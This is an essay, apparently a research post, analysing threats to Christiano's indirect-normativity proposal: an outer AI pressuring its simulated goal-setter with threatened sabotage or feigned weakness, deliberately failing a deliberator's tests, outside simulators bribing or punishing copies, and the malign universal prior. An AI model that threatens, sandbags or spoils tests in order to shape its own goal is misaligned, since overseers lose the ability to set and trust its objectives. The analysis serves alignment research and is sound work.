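Copies of one person can't catch a bias they all share, so a natural remedy is to simulate different people. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* suggests simulating many brains, possibly everyone's, and looking for a consensus. A mixed panel would be good at stopping one member from gaining a private advantage, since the others would have no reason to agree to it, although the members could still agree to divide the gains among themselves. The panel would be less effective against interests that all its members share. For example, if submitting an answer ends the process, it ends for all of them, so they could all have an interest in keeping it running.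 Their views would also have to stay diverse. After centuries together, the members might all agree because they had found the truth or because the most persuasive of them had won every argument, and the outer AI couldn't tell which from their unanimous answer.

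## Can the AI influence the deliberation that defines its goal?

An honest deliberator could still submit a bad goal if the outer AI found a way to put pressure on them. The AI may be able to do this even though the output of the defining process is a mathematical fact. No AI can change the number of primes, the example of such a fact in *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, but a deliberator may choose their answer with the AI's likely behaviour in mind. The output then depends on the AI's policy, the rule that fixes what it would do in response to each possible goal. An AI that knows this can choose its policy for its effect on the deliberator.

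### The 2012 exchange

Commenters on LessWrong argued about this when Christiano announced his proposal. One commenter liked the idea of returning a single number, but worried that the AI would use acausal control to make the hypothetical human output a definition that is easy to maximize. On further thought, the commenter called this a strong argument against indirect normativity in general, whatever kind of object the human outputs. The commenter seems right that the kind of object doesn't matter. An AI that prefers the goal "keep everyone fed" to "help everyone live well" would prefer it whether the deliberator writes a utility function or a program that returns a number.

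A second commenter replied that the AI has no control over a program that takes no input from it. This was "a kind of reverse AI box problem", in which the person in the box has to keep the AI out, whereas the usual worry is keeping a dangerous AI in. The commenter therefore wanted a process that takes no input at all and outputs its result blindly.

Christiano answered that the people inside would let the AI in once they were powerful enough, because that is how they would control it. He saw no real difference between letting it in and writing a utility function that invokes it. The second commenter was puzzled, since the deliberator only has to output something for the AI to optimize. A later comment suggested that the simulated people might involve the AI because they just want a definition that causes the outer AI to turn itself into a safe one, rather than a description of their values.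 To find one, they might partly simulate the AI, or reason about what it would do under each candidate. On this view, blindness is a safety rule that they may drop once they understand enough theory.

The blind-output reply also requires more than cutting the deliberator off from outside input. Even with no input, a deliberator who remembers volunteering for an AI project can wonder what the AI will do with each possible answer. Designers can't block that thought, so they would have to rely on the deliberator not to act on it.

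### A game with two goals

Suppose the deliberator is choosing between two goals. The demanding one is to help everyone live the life they would choose on reflection, and the easy one is to keep everyone alive and fed. The AI receives a score between 0 and 1 on whichever goal the deliberator submits, and it tries to get a high score. If it did its best, it would score 0.6 on the demanding goal and 1.0 on the easy one. It could also threaten to do the job badly, and score only 0.1, if the deliberator submits the demanding goal.

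The deliberator believes in the demanding goal and judges every outcome by it. Suppose a world where people are merely alive and fed is worth 0.3 by that standard. The deliberator would then prefer the easy goal done well to the demanding goal done badly.

| | Deliberator responds to the AI's policy | Deliberator ignores the AI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| AI threatens | Submits the easy goal. The AI scores 1.0 and the world is worth 0.3. | Submits the demanding goal. The AI scores 0.1 and the world is worth 0.1. |
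| AI cooperates | Submits the demanding goal. The AI scores 0.6 and the world is worth 0.6. | Submits the demanding goal. The AI scores 0.6 and the world is worth 0.6. |

Cooperating is worth 0.6 to the AI whether or not the deliberator gives in to threats. Threatening is worth 1.0 if the deliberator gives in and 0.1 if the deliberator ignores the threat, so the AI threatens only if it expects the deliberator to give in. A deliberator who ignores threats gets a world worth 0.6, twice as much as one who gives in, even though giving in is the better choice for anyone already facing the threat.

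The AI will rarely be certain which kind of deliberator it has, but it doesn't need to be. In the replies to *Extrapolating values without outsourcing*, a LessWrong post that opposed giving this work to simulated people, someone argued that a probabilistic prediction of the deliberator would be enough. A guess is enough for making threats, too. If the AI gives probability $p$ to a responsive deliberator, threatening pays more on average when

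$$1.0\,p + 0.1\,(1-p) > 0.6$$

which means when $p$ is above 5/9, or about 56%. If honest work on the demanding goal earned 0.9, the AI would have to be 89% sure, so the temptation is greatest when the deliberator asks for something the AI finds hard. A milder threat is also safer for the AI. Suppose it threatens to score 0.25 on the demanding goal. That is still worse than 0.3 for the deliberator, who still gives in, but the AI loses less if they don't, and it only has to be 47% sure.

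The threat is weak because the AI would lose by carrying it out. If the deliberator submits the demanding goal anyway, sabotage earns the AI 0.1 instead of the 0.6 it would get from honest work. An AI that takes its best estimate of the goal and picks the action that scores highest would do the honest work, and a deliberator who knew this could ignore its threats. To carry out the threat, the AI would have to choose a policy across all the outputs it might face, as an updateless reasoner does, or bind itself in some other way.

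The AI's decision theory matters before the deliberator has told it anything about decision theory. Christiano hoped to leave that subject to the process of reflection, with the AI behaving sensibly while it was uncertain of the result. This seems to work for most questions about decision theory, but not for whether to make threats, because an AI that starts out willing to make them could influence the conclusion meant to correct it.

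### What "first" means when nothing happens first

The deliberator would benefit from being committed to ignoring threats, and the AI would benefit from being committed to carrying them out. In an ordinary dispute, the side that visibly commits first has the advantage, because the other side then has to choose with that commitment already in place. But the deliberator's thousand years don't correspond to any actual dates, so it is unclear which side commits first. Perhaps nobody ever runs the simulation, and the AI only estimates how it would end.

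In this case, the choice that comes first is the one the other depends on, even if it isn't the earlier one. Suppose a commuter sets her alarm on Sunday night for a train that leaves at 8:10 on Monday. She sets it before the train leaves, but the timetable is first in this sense because her choice depends on it and the railway sets it without regard to her alarm.

If the deliberator's rule is "submit the demanding goal, whatever the AI would do", the AI can predict this, and its best response is to cooperate, so the deliberator is first. If the AI's rule is "sabotage the demanding goal, whatever the deliberator would do", and the deliberator works this out, their best response is to submit the easy goal, so the AI is first. If both follow these rules, they get the 0.1 in the top right of the table, the worst result for both.

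The deliberator and the AI might also each try to predict what the other will do before choosing. If the deliberator simulates the AI, which simulates the deliberator, and so on, the computation never ends. *Acausal normalcy*, an essay on agents that reason about each other without any contact, proposes that they use arguments or proofs instead, which avoid this regress. For example, the deliberator might prove from the AI's design, without running it, that the AI never sabotages a goal. But a proof of what the other side will do doesn't settle who should give way. The table has two stable outcomes, in which neither side could do better by changing its policy alone: a threatening AI with a responsive deliberator, and a cooperative AI with a stubborn deliberator.

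Updateless reasoning doesn't settle the question either, because there is no agreed account of which knowledge an updateless agent should disregard. A deliberator who reasons as though they knew nothing about the AI's policy may well decide to ignore threats. But an AI that reasons as though it knew nothing about this particular deliberator might decide to threaten them, if it thinks most deliberators would give in.

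The deliberator has an advantage over the AI, because the AI has to predict their output to do its job, while they could write a good goal without ever thinking about the AI's policy. They can also decide to ignore threats on the first day, before they learn anything that might tempt them to respond. This is the best argument for the blind-output reply. It also means that the unlimited computer may do harm, because it would let the deliberator foresee a threat in every detail, and that knowledge only changes the answer of someone willing to give in.

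One person replying to *An argument against indirect normativity*, a LessWrong post about threats from the outer AI and possibly other agents, was less worried because the simulated team could notice any problem that people can notice now, and could refuse to bargain with anyone until they were ready. But only the final output matters to the AI, so if the team ignores it for 900 years and starts responding in year 901, it has the same reason to threaten them as if they had responded from the start. The delay helps only if the team has learned by then how to bargain well or why it shouldn't bargain.

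### Threats and honest limits

A deliberator who ignores everything about the AI may miss something they need to know. Suppose the AI makes no threats but isn't very capable, so its best effort on the demanding goal would give a world worth 0.15, while the easy goal would give one worth 0.3. The easy goal would then be the better choice by the deliberator's own standard. A sensible rule would be to take account of what the AI can't do and disregard what it refuses to do.

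An AI can deliberately stay incapable. If it predicts that the deliberator will make allowances for weakness, it could avoid developing the skills that the demanding goal needs, and then it wouldn't have to refuse the goal. The deliberator would have to ask how the AI would have developed if, from the beginning, it had expected the deliberator to ignore its policy. Its weakness is a threat if it would have reached 0.6, but a real limit if it would have reached only 0.15.

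With the unlimited computer, the deliberator could try to find out by simulating an AI that expects a stubborn deliberator. An AI that picks its actions one at a time would reveal itself by not sabotaging, because sabotage would gain it nothing there. An updateless AI might sabotage anyway, reasoning that it may be in a test that a responsive deliberator is running, and accept 0.1 in the test to get 1.0 outside it. The test therefore works best on AIs that pick their actions one at a time, which were also the least likely to make the threat.

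Nobody has a general theory that would do better. In a reply to *An argument against indirect normativity*, one person argued that an AI stays vulnerable to blackmail unless its design includes a "no-blackmail equilibrium", a stable arrangement in which blackmail gains nothing, but admitted that nobody yet knew how to describe one. Another person doubted that blackmail is distinct from bargaining in general, and suspected that the word mostly expresses how it feels when a stronger party imposes an unfair bargain. The game gives some support to that doubt, because an AI that says "I'll put in my best work for an easier goal, but not for this one" could be making a threat or stating the terms of a job, depending on what it would have done if nobody were listening.

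### Controlling the score and controlling its authors

The AI is supposed to affect its own score, just as a student is supposed to affect her exam mark by learning the material and answering the questions. The student could also raise her mark without learning anything, by threatening to hand in a blank sheet and ruin the school's average unless the examiner sets an easy paper, but she isn't supposed to do that.

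The same distinction came up in the 2012 exchange. The outer AI does control the value that the definition returns, and should, but it should not control the simulated researchers who prepare the definition. If $D$ is the definition that the deliberator submits and $w$ is the world that the AI brings about, the score is

$$U = D(w)$$

A blind deliberator submits the same definition $D$ whatever the AI's policy is, so the AI can raise $U$ only by improving the world $w$. If the deliberator responds to the policy, the AI can also raise $U$ by changing $D$. In the game, a successful threat raises $U$ from 0.6 to 1.0, but under the definition the deliberator would have submitted without the threat, the world's score falls from 0.6 to 0.3.

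AIs that learn their values from living people have a related problem. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) worked out conditions under which it arises for some types of agents. For example, a household robot might adopt whatever goal its owner settles on. If the owner is choosing between restoring the whole garden and just watering the pots, and the robot expects a higher score for watering the pots, it has a reason to discourage the restoration by repeatedly mentioning the owner's bad back. The owner could notice these remarks, whereas a deliberator in a sealed process receives none, and any pressure they feel comes from their own reasoning about the AI.

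Armstrong also gave an example of an "indifferent" agent that avoids the problem entirely. In the game, the deliberator could try something similar by giving full marks for the best result the AI can achieve. If 0.6 on the demanding goal counted as 1.0, the AI would gain nothing by getting the easy goal instead, and it would lose a lot if a threat failed. But the deliberator would need to know that 0.6 is the best the AI can do. If they guessed 0.4, the AI could get full marks for mediocre work. To make a better guess, they would have to study the AI, which brings back the problem of an AI that makes itself look weak.

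### Where the line blurs

A goal's definition can refer to the AI without letting the AI influence the deliberator who writes it. For example, the deliberator could write a program that scores whichever world the AI brings about, without considering which world that would be.

The same goes for a definition that scores the AI's actions directly. Christiano's essay *Indirect decision theory* replaces the question "how good would I judge this world to be?" with "how good would I judge this action to be?", both asked after an idealized process of reflection. The designers then don't have to decide beforehand how an action leads to a world, or which worlds are likely. The people reflecting need to understand each action's consequences only as well as the AI does, because a consequence the AI can't foresee won't affect its choice. They would presumably give honest work a high mark and sabotage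 a low one, which is harmless if they mark each action on its merits. But if they give lazy actions high marks because they fear what the AI would do otherwise, the AI is controlling them.

The hardest case is a deliberator who is only trying to be careful. She drafts the demanding goal and, before submitting it, runs a simulation of the outer AI to check that it understands. The simulated AI neglects everyone, and the resulting world is worth 0.1. She rewrites the draft several times with the same result. Then she tries the easy goal, gets a world worth 0.3, and submits that. As far as she knows, she has found a bug and worked around it. But she has behaved exactly like the responsive deliberator in the table, and an AI that foresees her testing procedure has a reason to fail her tests.

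She could reduce the danger by choosing the goal before she runs any tests and using the tests only to improve its wording. The AI could still spoil the tests, but that wouldn't get it an easier goal. But if the AI has a genuine fault that no wording can fix, she will submit the demanding goal anyway and get a world worth 0.1.

The plan to have the AI turn itself into something safer may need less modelling than the 2012 comments suggest. Suppose the deliberator spends the thousand years designing a better AI, and submits a goal that gives the outer AI a score of 1.0 for switching itself off and running the new program. This goal is extremely easy to satisfy, but it may also be very good for everyone else, since an easy goal is harmful only when the outcome it rewards is bad. The outer AI would have nothing to gain from threats, because no other goal could give it a higher score. The deliberator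 would need to know little about the outer AI except that it can run a program. If the deliberator had written out the new AI's values in full, the new AI would also have no deliberator to put pressure on. Almost all of the difficulty would then be in getting the new program right.

*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* proposes doing without simulated researchers. Real researchers would work out how people actually make decisions, then idealize that procedure by its own standards. The AI would have no simulated person to frighten, but the procedure would still be based on how people decide, and people do give in to threats. Unless the idealization removed that tendency, the result could still depend on what the AI would do.

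## Can other agents who simulate the same person change the result?

Agents other than the outer AI also have a reason to care what the deliberator concludes. An outside simulator that wanted some control over a powerful AI might try to influence the person whose conclusions set the AI's goal. The simulator could be a civilization too far away to ever send a signal here, and it would never have to touch the AI or its computer.

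Another agent who simulates the person could change the result if the designers' formal definition picks out that agent's doctored version of the person. The doctored person may be honest and never find out. Even if the definition is sound, the agent could run copies of the person and treat them well or badly depending on what they submit, but this works only if the person gives in to the pressure.

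### When the definition picks out the wrong computation

The 2012 design uses a search to pick out H, its model of the person. If the search prefers simple explanations, H is roughly the shortest program that reproduces the brain recordings. That program doesn't have to be a model of a brain. Christiano's *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011), published four months before his design, describes several ways a search like this could go wrong.

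One hazard, which involves no other agents, is that the shortest description of a person's behaviour may be a description of the whole universe plus directions for finding the person in it. This could happen if the universe is deterministic and has a short description. The directions are short. The observable universe has a volume of about $4 \times 10^{80}$ cubic metres, so picking out one cubic metre takes about 268 bits, and picking out one second since the Big Bang takes another 59. A direct description of a brain might have to cover a hundred trillion synapses. Even if the laws of physics and the starting conditions took a million bits, and each synapse took only one, the universe would be the shorter description by a factor of about a hundred million.

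Christiano objected that we would then have learned nothing about the human in isolation. The 2012 design needs a model of a person that it can move into a new room and connect to the imaginary computer, T. A program that computes all of history contains the person only where they really were, in the scanner, and then they go home. The definition could still feed in text from T's terminal, but the recordings don't determine where in that universe the text should appear.

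An agent with far greater resources who simulates the person poses another hazard. The agent can run the experiment ahead of time and learn what the person will say, while the person can't predict the agent. That knowledge does no damage by itself, but a description of the agent's world, with directions for finding the simulation in it, would reproduce the recordings as well as a description of our own world would. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) similarly argues that the simplest way to predict a particular human may be to describe a simulation in another universe, and that whoever owns that simulation has reason to alter it.

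If the agent can change the person's surroundings, it controls the result of the experiment, and the person may never notice. For example, a simulator could reproduce the scanning session exactly and interfere only after the person enters the room with T. When the person asks T whether some policy would make people happier and T answers no, the simulator shows them a yes. After a thousand years of careful work based on false answers like this, an honest person would submit the goal that the simulator wanted. The simulator also controls what reaches T's keyboard, so it could use the unlimited computer for its own planning and wouldn't need to work out the whole scheme beforehand.

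The last hazard Christiano describes is a subject who follows timeless decision theory. This theory is related to updateless reasoning, and an agent who follows it chooses as if it were setting the output of every instance of its own reasoning. Such a subject may realize that others are trying to understand its behaviour and use that knowledge to shape what they find. If the data came from a questionnaire, a volunteer could do this by giving generous answers, but faking a brain recording seems much harder.

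Christiano thought that a different measure of complexity or a more specific model of computation might deal with some of these hazards, but he saw no ready solution to all of them. More data wouldn't be enough either. He later pointed out that observations of people quickly rule out models that get them slightly wrong, which makes unintentional errors less worrying. But a simulator that has been faithful so far passes every such test, and nobody can record how the person behaves in a room with an infinite computer.

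Picking the single shortest program also makes capture all or nothing. Say that the program containing the simulator is one bit shorter than the honest model of the person. A predictor that weighed both by the universal prior would give them odds of 2 to 1, so the honest model would keep a third of the weight. The definition ignores the honest model completely. The outer AI couldn't correct this, because it would be right about what its goal is. (If outsiders captured the AI's predictions instead, the goal would be fine and the AI would be wrong about it.)

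Designers can avoid this kind of capture by tying the definition to a real event. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a set-up in which a human thinks for a year in a sealed room. People then give the predictor the human's output, which it was supposed to predict. The right answer is whatever the human in the room actually writes, so no search decides who the human is. Other agents might still make the prediction wrong, but they couldn't change what is being predicted. However, somebody has to spend a year in the room without an infinite computer, and nobody can do that for a thousand years.

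### Mu

An AI without any brain recordings could have a similar problem. A LessWrong commenter described an AI that infers its values from how people behave. The AI can work out that an alien superintelligence, Mu, has a strong incentive to simulate it, so it concludes that it is probably in one of Mu's simulations. The apparent humans in these simulations are "mumans", which have Mu's values and pretend to be human in order to take over the AI's learning. An AI that believed this could watch ordinary people ask for food and shelter and conclude that they want whatever Mu wants. The commenter thought that most realistic AI designs would have this problem, whether or not they used the universal prior, because any AI has to reason about an environment too complex for it to simulate.

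The commenter accepted that an AI would have a good answer if it already knew its values. Suppose it is 99% sure of being in a simulation, but its choices matter a thousand times more if it isn't. The 1% chance of being outside then counts about ten times as much as the 99% chance of being inside, so it should act as if it were outside. But an AI that is still learning its values doesn't know how much is at stake in each case. If Mu's values turn out to be the right ones, events inside Mu's simulation might matter a great deal.

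Someone replied that Mu can tamper only with the AIs it simulates. If an AI's policy is to act as if it is not simulated, its simulated copies will learn the wrong values, but an AI in the real world will learn the right ones from real people. Mu would also have no reason to simulate an AI with this policy. The reply seems correct about the policy, but the same person conceded that designers would have to define formally which hypotheses the AI should set aside, and that this looks difficult.

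People have also questioned whether Mu's influence would be an attack at all. Wyeth (2025), in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, started from the intuition that if a sound method of forming beliefs takes interfering simulators seriously, we should too, but he later changed his mind somewhat. One problem with the intuition is that a well-calibrated belief can still be a bad guide to action. If Mu runs 99 simulated AIs for every real one, an AI that is 99% sure of being simulated is well calibrated. But the real AI, the only one that can affect people on Earth, would adopt Mu's values because it believes it is simulated when it is not.

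The 2012 design is somewhat less vulnerable to Mu. The recordings are part of the goal's definition, so the AI has the same goal inside Mu's simulation as outside it, and Mu can't substitute a muman for the recorded person. Mu could only give the AI misleading evidence about what the deliberator would conclude, such as fake psychology experiments suggesting that everyone values whatever Mu wants.

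### Rewards and punishments for copies

Even if the definition picks out the right person in the right room, an outside simulator could influence the result by running extra copies of that person in identical rooms. The simulator gives a pleasant life afterwards only to copies who submit the goal it wants. The copies' answers don't affect the outer AI. But the person can't tell whether they are a copy or the defining instance, whose answer does set the AI's goal, so any reasoning that persuades the copies to comply will also persuade the defining instance.

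Let $q$ be the deliberator's credence that they are a copy, $s$ what a copy gains by complying, and $c$ the harm done if the defining instance complies, all measured by the deliberator's own values. A causal reasoner complies when

$$q\,s > (1-q)\,c$$

which means when $q$ is above $c/(s+c)$. If a copy gains 1 and the harm is 100, the threshold is 100/101, or about 99%. That sounds like a demanding condition, but the simulator can meet it by running more copies. If the deliberator gives every instance equal weight, 101 copies are enough.

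| Harm if the defining instance complies (a copy gains 1) | Credence above which a causal reasoner complies | Fewest copies needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 100 | 99.01% | 101 |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 10,001 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% | 1,000,001 |

The number of copies grows only in proportion to the harm. A civilization with plenty of spare computing power might think it worth running a million copies to gain a say in how an AI uses a whole world.

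The formula assumes that some instance really has the defining role and knows that its answer matters. If nobody runs the defining process, every running instance is a copy. A deliberator who is certain that somebody is running them would then put $q$ at 100% and comply for the smallest reward, no matter how much harm this would do. The outer AI would correctly predict this and pursue the simulator's goal.

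A deliberator could also decide that what happens in a simulation matters less. In an example from another LessWrong thread, an agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she is a simulation, created only to make the real agent give in. If she gives in, she loses 10 if she is real and gains 10 if she is simulated. If she holds out, she gains 50 if she is real and loses 100 if she is simulated. On average, she gains nothing by giving in and loses 25 by holding out, so she gives in. If she counts simulated gains and losses at a thousandth of their size, she loses about 5 on average by giving in and gains about 25 by holding out, so she holds out.

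The argument for this discount is that a simulation depends on the computer running it, so someone who wins inside the simulation but loses outside it has still lost. This is convincing for achievements, because a copy who submits a wonderful goal has achieved nothing if no AI will pursue it. A deliberator who cared only about the future of the real world would see no gain in being a successful copy, so for them $s$ is zero and no number of copies is enough to bribe them. The argument is much weaker for pain, which hurts a conscious simulation just as much. The deliberator who is hardest to bribe is therefore someone who cares little about what happens to them, and designers may have trouble finding many such volunteers.

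When several simulators reward different goals, the person can still gain more by submitting one of those goals than by answering honestly. For example, one simulator might run 150 copies and reward goal A, while another runs 120 and rewards goal B. Each reward is worth 1, and submitting either goal does 100 worth of harm if the instance that defines the AI's goals does it. Goal A is then worth 50 more than an honest answer (150 − 100), because neither simulator rewards honesty. The honest answer would be the better choice if a third simulator ran 60 copies and rewarded them for answering as they would have done anyway.

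### When a policy of refusal works

In 2012, Christiano expected a properly formulated updateless theory to deal with simulators who have perverse motives, although he said this needed some thought. A commenter on Wyeth's post also treated the related problem of misled predictors as a decision theory problem, and said the solution is to refuse what the simulators want.

Refusal deters threats from outside agents for the same reason it deters the outer AI's. Suppose a simulator loses 1 unit of utility by running and punishing the copies, and gains 20 if it controls the outer AI. It will go ahead if it thinks the deliberator is more than 5% likely to give in. An updateless deliberator can keep refusing even after concluding that they are probably a copy, whereas a causal reasoner in the same position complies.

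To deter this outside simulator, the deliberator's chance of giving in must be below 5%. The threshold was 56% in the game with the outer AI, because a failed threat would ruin the AI's own score, while an outside simulator loses only some computing time. A deliberator who would hold out nine times in ten would therefore deter the outer AI in that game but not this simulator.

Refusal is also less attractive if the simulator might go ahead regardless. Let $f$ be the chance that it does so against someone it expects to refuse, and let $n$ be the number of copies, each of whom would lose $s$ as punishment. An updateless deliberator who cares about all the copies does better by refusing when

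$$f\,n\,s < c$$

With $s = 1$ and $c = 100$ as before, refusing a threat against 101 copies is right unless the simulator is at least about 99% likely to punish them anyway. This threshold falls to 10% with 1,000 copies and to 0.01% with a million. So a simulator that can run enough copies can succeed even if it seems unlikely to carry out pointless threats.

A simulator might get that reputation without being spiteful. If it threatens a thousand deliberators from a thousand worlds, it may not bother to predict each of them. If 100 give in, the project is worthwhile, and the other 900 suffer however firmly they refuse. Other simulators may run copies for their own reasons, perhaps to study the history of AI. Refusal can't stop those copies from existing, and adding a punishment to a simulation that is running anyway may take almost no extra resources. The simulator still gains nothing by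 punishing someone who is certain to refuse, but it also saves very little by leaving them alone.

Rewards are harder to refuse, even for an updateless deliberator. If a simulator offers each of 1,000 copies a pleasant life worth 1, complying gains 1,000 and costs 100. Refusing would remove the simulator's motive to run the copies, but the 1,000 pleasant lives would be lost too. Complying is therefore a good trade by the deliberator's own values. The people outside would probably disagree, because they bear the cost and get none of the benefits.

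Some designers might want an AI to make trades like this. *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) proposes it as a second-best plan for people who can't work out in time how to give an AI the right values. The AI would partly want something that it can't provide for itself but that distant AIs could provide with few resources, such as a particular one-megabyte data file in every region the size of the observable universe. The distant AIs would make these files, and in exchange our AI would give some weight to what they want, without any signals passing between them. If some of the distant AIs cared about the civilizations that build AIs, we might benefit.

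In his example, an AI that would otherwise fill $10^{11}$ galaxies with paperclips multiplies its score by

$$1 + 0.1\,U_2$$

where $U_2$ is the fraction of distant AIs that make a cookie. Bostrom says that the AI would give up to a billion galaxies to raise this fraction by one percentage point. His formula seems to give about 100 million, since the rise increases the score by only a tenth of a percent, but that is still a great deal to pay for some data files.

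A deliberator who wants as many of their copies as possible to live well has unintentionally acquired a value that outsiders can satisfy anywhere with few resources, but that the deliberator can't satisfy from inside the simulated room. Bostrom hoped that at least some outsiders would be friendly, but a simulator that targets this deliberator does so because it wants something from the deliberator.

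Bostrom also worried that distant AIs would create copies of themselves to get more weight in the bargain, and he suggested counting only AIs with independent origins. A deliberator could similarly limit the influence of copies by letting their total concern for them level off. If no number of happy copies were worth more than 50 units of value in total, no simulator could use them to persuade the deliberator to choose a goal that does 100 units of harm. A similar limit on concern for suffering would protect against threats, but it is harder to defend because it implies that after some point another tortured copy makes no difference.

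### What an outside simulator would have to know

To capture the definition, the simulator has to match the recordings exactly, and they contain too much information to guess. Bostrom's distant AIs could find the right cookie by trial and error, because a superintelligence could make a septillion different kinds if each took no more resources than a floppy disk. But a septillion guesses cover only about 80 unknown bits, and a terabyte of brain recordings contains eight trillion. Even if the recordings compressed extremely well, the simulator would have to derive them, probably by simulating a universe like ours until someone in it was scanned.

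Putting pressure on copies takes less precision. In the example of the hundred closed offices, the occupant could learn nothing from a random ticket number about whether the office was real. Similarly, a simulator could fill its rooms with slightly different people with slightly different memories, and the real deliberator couldn't tell from their own memories that they were the real one. The simulator only has to know roughly what sort of person ends up in such a room and how they reason. Even that may be hard to learn from far away. Bostrom expected that distant AIs wouldn't know the exact nature of our AI or our civilization, and might be unable to help particular people on Earth.

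The simulator also can't tell the copies what it wants without revealing that they are copies. The defining process contains no messages from simulators, so anyone who received one would know that their answer set no AI's goal. They could comply without doing harm, and the simulator would learn nothing about how to influence the defining instance. The deliberator therefore has to work out the whole offer alone, including who is making it and which goal earns the reward. A simulator that wanted an obscure goal would need a deliberator who was clever enough to guess it and willing to act on the guess.

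There may be a more basic limit on what simulators can know. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* doubts that agents inside a computable world could foresee the behaviour of anyone who uses the universal prior, because no program can compute that prior. A reply to the post argued that agents can often understand a process well enough to control it with far less computing power than they would need to run it. For example, people can prove that a program never divides by zero without running it on every possible input. T raises the same difficulty, since no simulator with finite resources could run it for as long as a deliberator might ask. But a simulator could predict that the deliberator will be frightened without reproducing all of T's calculations.

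T could also help the deliberator find out who is running them. They could make up a 256-bit cryptographic fingerprint and ask T for an input that produces it. With a well-designed hash, finding one by trial and error takes about $10^{77}$ attempts, which T could manage but no computer that people could build would. The deliberator could check the answer with pencil and paper in a few days. A copy whose terminal failed this test would know they were a copy, and could submit whatever earned the reward without harming the world outside. The defining instance's terminal would pass, so they would answer honestly. A simulator might defeat the test by editing the copy's memory or steering them towards a fingerprint it had already solved, but it would have to do this for every test the deliberator might invent in a thousand years.

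## Why would agents inside a predictor's hypothesis try to control its predictions?

The outer AI acts on its estimate of what the defining process would output, so agents inside one of the predictor's hypotheses only have to make that estimate wrong to influence its actions. They don't have to capture the goal's definition or put pressure on the deliberator, as outside simulators do.

A predictor's hypothesis can be a program that computes a whole world. What that world's inhabitants do helps determine the program's output, which counts towards the predictor's forecast. Inhabitants who knew this could act to shift the forecast.

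### From short programs to false predictions

Christiano made the argument in a 2016 blog post. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* later added examples and replies to objections. The Solomonoff prior is another name for the universal prior. The argument has six steps.

1. Some very short programs compute whole worlds. The Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on or off depending on their neighbours, takes only a few lines of code, yet patterns in it can carry out any computation. The universal prior penalizes a program for its length but not for its running time, so a world can run for as long as it likes.
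2. Some of these worlds produce agents with preferences. Evolution needs little more than things that copy themselves imperfectly, so it probably happens in many worlds. Agents who spread gradually come to control most of their world.
3. The agents work out their own physics and find that a short program computes it. They then know that the universal prior gives their world a fair amount of weight, and that anyone who predicts with this prior is in effect consulting them.
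4. They look for the output channel, the rule that turns the state of their world into predicted data. They can't observe the rule, but they can list the simplest candidates and take control of the places that those candidates read.
5. They choose a predictor whose decisions they would like to influence, work out what data it has seen, and write the same data in those places. Their world's program now fits the predictor's observations, so it keeps its weight while most other programs lose theirs.
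6. When a prediction will decide something they care about, they write whatever will get them the decision they want.

People on Earth could attempt something similar. One program in the universal prior computes our universe and, from the year 2100, prints a 1 every hour if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon and a 0 if there isn't. We could make this program print any message by moving iron on and off the Moon. The rule is long and arbitrary, so the program has almost no weight, and sensible agents would look for a place to write that is simpler to specify. A LessWrong commenter imagined a universe whose exact centre is close enough to reach by rocket. The inhabitants leave a plaque there, and anyone who computes their universe and looks at the centre will read it.

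Switching from correct predictions to lies makes a program longer when the switch has to be written into it, as in the earlier example of a program that prints 01 three times and then ones. A malign hypothesis contains no such instruction. It specifies the laws of a world and an output channel, and the agents' decision to lie follows from those laws. The lie therefore adds nothing to the program's length, but the world and the channel do, so the hypothesis still has to compete with ordinary ones on length.

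### The story from inside

Christiano later called his 2016 post pretty unclear. In a 2021 discussion with the researcher Michael Cohen, who doubted that the agents could succeed, Christiano retold the argument as a story in the agents' own voice. He said the story wasn't especially realistic and that he only wanted to clear up common confusions.

The narrators belong to a very old civilization that has spread throughout its universe. Its physicists discover that a Turing machine (a simple mathematical model of a computer) with just 22 states could produce all of their physics. They have simulated vast numbers of other civilizations and know that perhaps one in a million uses Turing machines to define a universal prior. They don't find small Turing machines deep or beautiful in themselves. So their universe looks like a hypothesis that a computer scientist elsewhere would list, and they take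 this as a clue to why it has these laws.

They don't need to be sure, because the tiny fraction of their resources they set aside is enough for a billion billion years of research. The researchers study who uses universal priors, what data they use and what they decide. They also list the ways their own Turing machine might produce output, and cross off those they can't influence and those that have already printed a great deal. For the rest, they try high-energy experiments that might make the machine print a digit, enormous structures that an output rule might pick out, and huge numbers of ordinary cameras. They keep writing messages this way indefinitely and never find out whether anyone has read one.

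If one of their targets were an AI of the 2012 kind, the message might be a terabyte of brain recordings with every digit correct, followed by the supposed conclusion of a thousand-year deliberation that never happened.

### Reasons to bother and reasons not to

One reader of *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* asked why agents would care about a universe that has no causal connection to theirs. The reply was that many people would fill another universe with happy lives if they could. This would be a low priority for everyone, but a civilization that controls most of its own universe would eventually get to most of its low priorities. Agents could also have themselves recreated in the new universe.

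Another commenter thought the agents would gain very little from controlling the predictions. Since the program that computes their world has to be very simple, they could recreate only the general kind of life that evolves there. This seems to confuse the program with its output. A short program can print a very long message, so agents who control the output could describe themselves in as much detail as they liked.

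Different civilizations would want different things, so their efforts might cancel out. But a hypothesis's weight falls so quickly with its length that one simple world might dominate any particular decision. Even if a hundred civilizations were equally well placed, each could act with a probability of 1% and get a hundredth of the gains on average. In Christiano's story, the civilizations probably bargain early on to avoid wasting resources.

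Cohen thought that trying to lie would be suicidal for the agents. Suppose they believe they exist only because someone is running their world to make predictions. That person will stop running it at the first wrong prediction. Hardly anyone would vote to end their world for a single chance to mislead a stranger, and even the few who wanted influence would do better to carry on as normal.

Christiano replied that he wasn't imagining anyone actually running the world. The predictor only reasons about what its inhabitants would do, so a wrong prediction doesn't end anything. This answers the objection, but the agents' motive now depends on their decision theory. Like a deliberator whom nobody runs, they can affect the AI only through its reasoning about them, and a causal reasoner wouldn't count that as a benefit. Christiano accepted that the argument is weaker if few agents act on this kind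 of influence, and fails if none do. He thought it was most robust if the predictor actually simulates the early history of some civilizations to check whether they commit to this strategy. The agents would then have an ordinary causal reason to commit.

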